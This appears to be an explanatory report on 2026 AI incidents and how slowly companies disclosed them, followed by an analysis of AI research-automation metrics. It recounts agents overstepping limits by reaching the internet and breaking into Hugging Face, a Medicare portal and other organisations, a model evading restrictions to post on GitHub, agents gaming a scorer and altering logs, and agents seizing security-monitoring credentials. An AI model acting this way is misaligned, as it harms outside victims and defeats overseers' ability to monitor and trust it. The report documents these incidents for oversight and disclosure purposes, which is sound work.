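Results from public models make the unreleased models' proofs harder to interpret. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Meta said that mathematicians had solved five open problems with its Muse Spark model through an ordinary chat window.

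The closest comparison is with work on related fluid equations. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published results on these equations on the day OpenAI made its Navier–Stokes announcement. According to Willison, they had worked for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's problem may have been harder, but its team had thousands of agents. The difference between the two results therefore reflects the problems, the people and the budgets as well as the models.

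OpenAI could measure the gap between its unreleased and public models much better by giving its best public model the same 4,000 problems under the same procedure. The gap in mathematics would be small if the public model solved 300 of the 372 families, and very large if it solved ten. Everything OpenAI has published about the manuscripts is compatible with either result.

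## The Hugging Face attack and the delay before outsiders learn of incidents

Companies choose when to publish their models' proofs, and employees choose whether to talk to reporters, but an incident can become public without anyone inside the company deciding to reveal it. If a model breaks into someone else's computers, the victim may notice. In July 2026, Hugging Face told the public about an attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

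### Who knew what, from May to August

The attack came from an internal OpenAI test of how well the company's models could hack, run with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were not supposed to have open internet access, but they got online and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking test. The people on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service,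 OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders handling it did not know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI fixed some weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but states that the company did not know which model powered it. Hugging Face thought it might be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open model run without safeguards. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking.

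No person had ordered the attack. The agents had gone beyond their task inside an AI company, as in the scenario of misaligned agents within a company's systems. But for five days, the public evidence suggested that people had used AI to attack a company.

OpenAI did not know this either. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led investigators to Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had saved. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

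OpenAI might have worked out the connection alone, since it had found the credentials before it called Hugging Face. But Hugging Face's investigation gave OpenAI an immediate match, and Hugging Face's public post meant OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself secret.

OpenAI's announcement (2026) mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use with safeguards, and "an even more capable pre-release model". That wording suggested that the second model was a product on its way to customers. A week later OpenAI explained that it was an internal research prototype that the company had never meant to release. The prototype was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it.

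Agents running the prototype carried out most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data. The internal prototype and the public model were given the same test, unlike with the mathematical proofs, so the result is modest evidence that the prototype was better at sustained hacking.

Outsiders learned the scale of the attack on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report and three independent researchers published theirs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were seeking the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues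 concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so they could cheat on tasks they could not complete.

In both accounts, the agents were cheating on a test and had no larger plan against people. The August findings are still much stronger evidence of misalignment than the July announcement, because they show that hundreds of agents joined the attack and that many recognised in their reasoning records that it was outside their task.

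The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days without payment from the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That scope excluded the earlier warnings and OpenAI's response to them, so the public account of what OpenAI knew, and when, comes from OpenAI alone. Platformer points out that no rule required the company to publish this much detail.

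### The model OpenAI had already paused

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack, OpenAI also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about earlier trouble with another unreleased model. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and had announced in May that the model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. When some staff began using it, it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not predicted. In one case, the model was told to post results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour getting around restrictions and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

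OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also added a monitor that examines long tasks as a whole, since each step can look harmless on its own. It then restored limited access, several weeks before the public heard about any of this.

Outsiders could see part of the incident all along. The GitHub post described a faster way to train a small language model, and people competing to set training records used the method in their own entries. They had no way to know that the model had broken its restrictions to publish it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* calculates that OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened. The company's announcement of the Erdős result in May did not mention any misbehaviour.

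OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access, but the statement covered only one model, under its new monitor. The attack on Hugging Face had taken place the week before, in tests without those protections, so anyone who took the statement as reassurance about OpenAI's internal models in general would have been misled.

### How long the public waited

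OpenAI's July announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs of its hacking tests, and by the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm.

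A similar review at OpenAI found another break-in. On 18 June one of its agents, while researching public medical spending, had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal holds combined figures on the use of health care, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, and the prime minister told the public two weeks later.

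Google also had an incident, in May, and confirmed it around 19 September after press reports. Its dates are less certain than the others.

The table counts days from the first known unauthorised act until the public learned that the company was involved.

| Incident | Began | Who detected it | Who disclosed it | Days | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI recognised its own role on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing the source; OpenAI on 21 July | 10 | The victim had already gone public |
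| OpenAI model posts on GitHub | By about 11 May | OpenAI, which soon closed the post | OpenAI on 20 July | At least 70 | OpenAI's own decision, after it had added safeguards |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by mid-August | The Australian government on 24 September | 98 | OpenAI's notice to the government on 10 September |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April | Anthropic on 23 and 24 July | Anthropic on 30 July | 91 to 120 | A review that followed OpenAI's announcement |
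| Google's incident | May | Unclear | Google, around 19 September | About 111 to 141 | Press reports |

The delay was by far the shortest in the one case where the victim noticed the attack and published first. Neither the Australian government nor the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Having an outside victim therefore helps make an incident public, but often only because the AI company discovers the incident and then has to tell the victim.

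### Failing to notice, investigating and keeping quiet

A long delay may mean that a company had not noticed an incident, was still investigating it, or had chosen not to disclose it. Each explanation gives outsiders a different reason to distrust a company's silence. If the company fails to notice incidents, outsiders can learn little from its silence about how its models behave, even if its managers are honest. If it investigates for weeks before speaking, they can learn little about recent events. If it chooses to keep quiet, then even after a long silence there may be incidents that it understands well but has not disclosed.

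Anthropic's delay was almost entirely due to not noticing the incidents. At least 84 days passed between the earliest incidents and the start of its review. Anthropic then took a day to find all three cases, three more days to notify the organisations and another three to publish.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on emails and texts, reports that OpenAI had logged the activity by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to notice the Medicare breach and then at least 29 days to tell the government. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

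The government was largely responsible for the final 14 days of the delay before the public learned of the incident. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that government staff checked once a day. They read the message on 11 September, told Australia's cyber-security agency four days later and did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

OpenAI had moved much faster in July, when it published preliminary findings within a day of linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. That attack was more serious, and other companies needed to know about it to protect themselves. Hugging Face had also already disclosed it publicly. Even so, OpenAI's decision to publish before finishing that investigation suggests that the 29-day wait was partly a choice.

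The GitHub post is the clearest case of a company knowing about an incident and keeping quiet. OpenAI closed the post quickly and understood the problem well enough to withdraw the model from staff. It may have wanted safeguards in place before it described the failure. That would explain some of the wait, but not why the company publicised the same model's mathematical work in the meantime without mentioning the risks.

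The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify because different people at OpenAI knew different things. One team had seen misbehaviour in late May, on-call staff had judged an alert tolerable in June, and the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not have all the information. OpenAI could be said to have known of the danger from 26 May, 46 days before the attack, or only from 20 July, because nobody had connected these events before then.

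### What companies miss in their own use of AI

The blog post *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* concludes from a review of public materials that companies left most internal use unmonitored, even when their models wrote security-critical code or analysed the results of safety tests. Public discussion of internal deployment tends to assume, by contrast, that the company knows what its models are doing and only needs to tell outsiders. The post advises readers to assume that a company cannot see all the ways its models are used internally unless it specifically says otherwise.

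The 2026 incidents support that advice, but monitoring varied even within a single company. OpenAI had a monitor for the long-horizon model that it gave back to its staff. Its public products had protections that, by its own account, would have flagged the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe, but it did not apply them to the hacking tests. OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength. Protections that block hacking would have spoiled that measurement, but a monitor that only alerted staff would not have.

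Outside contractors make it even harder for a company to know what its models are doing. Anthropic's three incidents happened in test environments connected with another firm, and neither firm knew the machines had internet access. Anthropic said watching the test logs as they came in would have helped expose the mistake sooner.

A company that keeps thorough logs must also be able to trust them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered the record to show a different command from the one actually run. The changes were small, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. But the same techniques could hide an incident from a company that relied on such records.

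These blind spots make a company's reassurances less reliable. On 28 July OpenAI said that its review so far had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, it had not yet found the Medicare breach, which had happened 40 days earlier. OpenAI may have been sincere, and it might still rank the Medicare breach as less severe, but its statement could cover only the records that staff had already examined.

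Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report incidents involving internal AI systems to governments and auditors. These reports would also be limited to what the companies had noticed. According to one view quoted in Transformer, even the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the reporting duties in state laws.

### The incidents that outsiders never see

Known incidents are a biased sample of all incidents, because those that affect outsiders are more likely to become public. Besides attacking Hugging Face, for example, agents took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems on 19 July and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. Some of them were running a different internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra. No outside organisation was harmed. The public heard about this episode because OpenAI was already explaining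 the attack on Hugging Face, and without that attack it might have stayed private.

Such a sample can mislead. Suppose a company has 40 incidents in a year, 36 confined to its own systems and four that reach outsiders, and the public learns of three from each group. Anyone counting the six known cases would think that half of all incidents reach outsiders, when the true share is a tenth. The true total would also be almost seven times their count.

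The number of known cases also depends on how hard companies look for them. The incidents in the table began between April and July, but all of them became public between July and September. Many came to light because companies searched old records after Hugging Face's discovery, so a count by disclosure date would make the rise in misbehaviour look more sudden than it was.

For the same reason, a company with no known incidents may have safer models or may have checked less. Anthropic found six offending runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is more informative than a count of three incidents because it accounts for the number of runs Anthropic searched. But Anthropic was looking for models that had reached the internet from hacking tests, so the rate doesn't measure misbehaviour in its everyday research.

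The incidents that would matter most may also be the hardest to see. Transformer describes how a model could sabotage research by altering a few results or steering staff towards dead ends. Such sabotage would have no outside victim, and researchers often cannot tell a sabotaged experiment from one that failed for ordinary reasons. The agents at OpenAI, by contrast, crashed a service and set off several alarms, but still went on to attack another company.

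The absence of known sabotage is therefore only weak evidence that none is happening. Suppose that if sabotage were happening, the public would have a 5% chance of hearing about it within a year, and that if it were not, there would be no false reports. The probability of a year without reports would then be 95% with sabotage and 100% without it. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, so an outsider who initially put the chance of sabotage at 50% would lower it only to about 49%.

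## Anthropic's automation index and other companies' figures on AI doing AI research

Most of what outsiders know about how AI companies use their models day to day comes from statistics the companies choose to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic each released such statistics in September 2026, eleven days apart. Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

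That sounds like a direct measure of AI research automation. How strongly it supports the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on what Anthropic counted and whether handing work to AI speeds up progress.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research work on a scale that Epoch AI developed. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

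Anthropic had its own models do the rating, based on records of its staff's work, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of any standard method. A model might rate AI work too leniently, but the records could also bias its ratings. An agent logs every step it takes, while a researcher who solves a problem on a walk leaves no record of it. Human and AI raters who rely on such records will therefore tend to give the agent too much credit.

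Most of the work was still at AL3, the level below "leads". Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. Subtracting the 26% at AL4 leaves at least 64% at AL3, so in August a person closely directed the typical piece of research at Anthropic.

Accounts of the starting point differ slightly. Mint and Business Today put the share below 1% in February, and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls it "effectively nothing" at the start of the year. Chan and colleagues, citing the same Anthropic post, give 1% in March. These accounts are compatible if the share reached 1% in early spring. Either way, the share rose by about 25 percentage points, to 26%. Expressing the rise as a multiple would be misleading, because the starting share is so close to zero that small differences in it change the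 result greatly. Chan and colleagues also describe the 26% as work that AI "autonomously completed", which is stronger than Anthropic's definition of AL4.

The rise looks steep partly because the index counts only work above a fixed threshold, so even steady progress can produce a steep rise. For example, if the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve and Claude's ability improves at a constant rate, the share of tasks it can lead could rise from 1% to 26% in six months and then to about 85% in the next six. The share would then level off near 100%, even though Claude was still improving at the same rate.

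"Supervises" is also a loose term, since it could cover both a person who reads every change and one who glances at the final result. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system read the transcripts afterwards. Each week it flagged roughly 100,000 of them, or one or two in every thousand, and passed about 50 of those to people. These figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so the system sent people roughly one in every one to two million. The researchers who assigned the tasks presumably read far more.

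### Why the companies' figures cannot be compared

Anthropic's best-known earlier statistic is Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase. Its report *When AI builds itself* puts that share at more than 80% in May 2026, and Chan and colleagues note that it had been in the low single digits in January 2025. They also quote Google, which reports using AI in "almost all work that involves writing code or configuration" but gives no percentage in that statement.

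In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post's measurements of how OpenAI's researchers use agents suggest that the intern needs a good deal of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

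| Company's figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude leads 26% of AI research and development (August 2026) | Work in which AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt, in the judgement of Anthropic's models | How closely people supervise, and how much the work matters |
| Anthropic: Claude writes over 80% of merged code (May 2026) | Code that enters the company's codebase | Who designed the code, and how long people spent checking it |
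| Google: AI has a part in almost all coding and configuration work | Work in which AI plays any part | How large that part is |
| OpenAI: an automated "research intern" exists (September 2026) | Whether a system can do well-defined tasks under direction | How often it succeeds, and how much research consists of such tasks |
| OpenAI: people intervened in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | Tasks with a clear outcome that ended in success | How many tasks failed, and how much help people gave |
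| OpenAI: agents work 3.1 days for each day of human labour (August 2026) | The agents' running time | The value of what they produce |

These figures can't be converted into one another because they measure shares of different things. An engineer might specify ten functions, have Claude write them all, and correct the results line by line. Claude would then have written nearly all of the code but led none of the work. A company whose engineers all worked this way would report close to 100% for code and 0% on Anthropic's index. If another engineer asks Claude to spend a week testing settings with existing tools and report the best one, Claude may lead the whole task without adding any code to the codebase.

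Anthropic and OpenAI both drew on work by Epoch AI, which has published a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch calls the list a "best first attempt". Anthropic used the automation levels, while OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into Epoch's six phases of research, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings.

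OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of that text. This fits the company's statement that people still set research priorities, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because stating a decision takes far fewer words than writing a program.

### From code to research output

A company can easily count how much of its code AI writes, but that number doesn't measure the pace of AI progress. AI-written code may not save people much work, the work it does save may not lead to more research, and more research may not lead to better models sooner.

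AI-written code may be worth less than code that engineers write themselves. *My picture of the present in AI* describes it as generally sloppier, less reliable and less well understood, though often tolerable in AI research. According to a guess in an October 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog, engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort.

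Work other than coding also limits the gain. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI does 80% of the coding without taking any of that time, the researcher still spends 8% of the original total on code and 60% on everything else. The work takes 68% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.5x. Even if AI did all the coding, the speed-up would be less than 1.7x.

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that hasn't been sped up limits the speed of the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when human review of code became the new bottleneck. Review also reduces the savings in the example. If checking the AI's code took a quarter as long as writing it, the total would rise to 76%, and the speed-up would fall to 1.3x.

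METR (2026) used a different method in July and reached a higher estimate. It started from an eightfold rise in code output and assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI. It then applied the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, which raises the increase in code output to the power of coding's share of time. Eight to the power of 0.5 is about 2.8, so researchers would be about 2.8 times as productive.

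The formula gives a higher answer because it allows for substituting code for other work. For example, a researcher might run a dozen quick experiments instead of reasoning carefully about which one to run. The 1.5x example keeps the mix of work fixed, so code output could grow no faster than research output. An eightfold rise in code must therefore mean that each result now involves much more code, that much of the new code is padding, or both.

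METR partly accounted for this. Its estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. METR also warned that AI may simply write longer programs, which would make the eightfold figure misleading. But the estimate could also be too low, because METR assumed that AI helped only with code.

OpenAI's figures on agents are closer to research itself. Before June, agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. The 3.1 figure includes time agents spent on work that failed, and as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

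Success rates would be more informative, but people disagree about what they show. OpenAI reports that from January to July its agents generally became more successful at tasks of several lengths. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, concluded in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks was flat.

The choice of tasks can produce either result. For example, 80% of requests in January might be short tasks, with a 90% success rate, and 20% long ones, with a 40% success rate. By July the agents might succeed at 95% of short tasks and 70% of long ones, so researchers trust them with more long tasks, which now make up 60% of requests. The overall success rate would be 80% in both months, although the agents had improved at both kinds of task. OpenAI reduces this problem by separating tasks by length. But it used an AI classifier to judge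 success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may include much of the open-ended work that matters most in research.

More modest evidence also supports OpenAI's view that agents are saving researchers time. Fewer researchers now ask for technical help on one of the company's main internal channels, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because attendance fell. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone instead. These changes are little evidence of scientific judgement, but they do involve a problem that used to delay researchers.

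### From research output to the pace of progress

More research does not bring proportionally faster progress, partly because experiments need chips. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may not have caused the increase. It expects overall progress to lag behind measures like this one.

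A security restriction that OpenAI imposed in August offers some evidence about how scarce chips are. On 7 August, after early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI limited work on the model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59%. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of that decline. Researchers apparently had other experiments ready to run, which suggests that chips were limiting them more than ideas or code. If so, faster coding would partly add to the experiments waiting for chips. The replacement experiments may have been less valuable, though, and OpenAI did not measure that.

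Estimates of the productivity gain needed to double the pace of progress vary widely. Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos Preview implied a gain of about 40x. Redwood Research guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough, and understands the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply about eight times. If the pace rises with productivity raised to some fixed power, as before, METR's 2.8x gain for researchers would speed up progress by 1.2x on Anthropic's assumption, 1.4x on the AI Futures Project's and 1.6x on Redwood's. An eightfold rise in code would then correspond to a 20% to 60% rise in the pace of progress.

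Some of the delegated research is also aimed at safety and may not make models more capable. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 12% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI-driven research.

### Whether Anthropic's pace has doubled

A company with scores for all its internal models can avoid this chain of assumptions by measuring how fast the models improve. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is roughly two years of progress in one, so checking it requires this kind of measurement. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors). That estimate did not establish a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, let alone one caused by AI.

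On 5 November METR published a higher figure, after spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x.

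METR's figure differed from Anthropic's published estimates partly because of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7x, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. In October, a careful outsider could therefore reasonably have believed that progress was gradual, even though the internal scores suggested otherwise.

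Outsiders who relied on Anthropic's own risk reporting would also have had an outdated picture. METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report from August and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic has probably reached or nearly reached its threshold if all acceleration counts, but it may not have if only AI's contribution counts. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and stressed that this number was very uncertain. A pace 1.9 times the old one adds 0.9 of a year's worth of progress per year. If AI caused 80% of that, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x. The same calculation at the ends of METR's interval gives 1.4x and 2.4x. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed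 the threshold already.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood relative to its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

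Staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls in October, they estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a company. The answers also fit almost any view of how much bottlenecks limit progress. A true twelvefold gain would speed up progress by 1.6x under Anthropic's earlier assumption and 2.9x under Redwood's, and METR's 1.9x is between the two.

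### Whether a loop has begun

Anthropic's models began to improve faster while its staff were handing more research to AI, which suggests a loop. In the spring, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute. Later models have added more data points, and METR is confident that the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, did not cause the acceleration. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains from newer systems are probably approaching the level that would set off an intelligence explosion.

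The first argument against this is that progress has accelerated like this before without much help from AI. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, long before companies delegated research to AI on today's scale. It links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to growing use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace by itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and again linked it to reasoning models.

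This precedent does not fully explain Anthropic's recent speed-up, since METR's comparison period began in March 2024 and already included most of the earlier gain. But METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It also concedes that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and that the index, whose tasks are easy to check, may exaggerate the improvement.

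People also disagree about what using AI in research amounts to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, records that some participants saw the practice as a "mundane extension of existing software tools". Programmers have always used software to write better software, without setting off an intelligence explosion. Anthropic took a middle position in June. The Decoder reports that the company saw itself on a path where AI makes research far more efficient but people keep control of the direction of the research.

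A doubled pace would not prove that a loop existed. If better tools made research twice as fast and then stopped improving, progress would stay at twice the old pace. In a loop, the multiple would keep growing as each model helped to build the next. The published estimates rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5x to 1.9x, but they came from different sets of models, and METR's interval is wide enough to include them all.

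Anthropic's index does little to settle the matter. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous work has contributed little so far. Work at the "collaborates" level may therefore account for most of the present acceleration, and the 26% that Claude leads may matter more as a sign of what comes next. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it. METR also found that a staff survey the company relied on provided little evidence about overall risk.

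The index would probably have risen whether or not a loop had begun. If the chance of a rise were 90% with a loop and 60% with only ordinary improvements in tools, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5. Someone who had put the chance of a loop at 20% should then raise it to only 27%. METR's finding is stronger evidence, because ordinary improvements in tools are less likely to double a company's pace without faster growth in computing power. But the case for a loop depends heavily on METR's judgement that AI caused most of the change, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

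## OpenAI's publication of its pretraining scores

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a measure its researchers use to track their own progress. In the post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki charted how well the company's models predict text, from GPT-3.5 to a model the public could not yet use. AI companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki accepted that competitors would learn where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing.

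He also proposed that companies use the measure to set common limits on AI development. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, notes that the proposal came while many people in the industry were alarmed by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research.

### How log-perplexity works

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The result is called a base model. Companies then train the base model further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and reason through problems.

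Log-perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Testers take the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really did come next, and average the results over all *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20% to three correct tokens. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average is 0.80. Raising *e* to the power of −0.80 converts the score to a typical probability of 45%. This is lower than the ordinary average of 53% because the formula gives more weight to low probabilities.

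These conversions assume natural logarithms, the usual choice for this measure, which is also called cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026) also uses natural logarithms to explain OpenAI's chart in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. With base-2 logarithms, a score of 0.99 would mean a typical probability of 50% instead of 37%.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model | Ability that OpenAI links to the score |
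|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Recent models | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | The model that began producing major mathematical results | Answers to long-standing open problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Expected later | Unknown |

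Small differences in score add up over a long text. A model that scores 0.76 would give a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that GPT-4 would. A computer could use the better model's predictions to store the same text in about 16% less space, since tokens to which a model assigns a higher probability need fewer bits. For this reason, Pachocki describes pretraining as building a "compressor".

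The idea that better compression brings greater intelligence is older than OpenAI's post. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2024) noted that few people had tested the idea and reported a linear relationship between the two. Pachocki goes further and argues that surprising new abilities arise mainly through progress on this one measure. He does not claim that anyone can predict which abilities will arise at which score, and says he does not know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. He adds that OpenAI may not yet be testing for whatever appears there.

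### Little change for almost three years, then a steep fall

Mowshowitz points out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2 Astra. The unreleased model at the end of the chart scores lower still.

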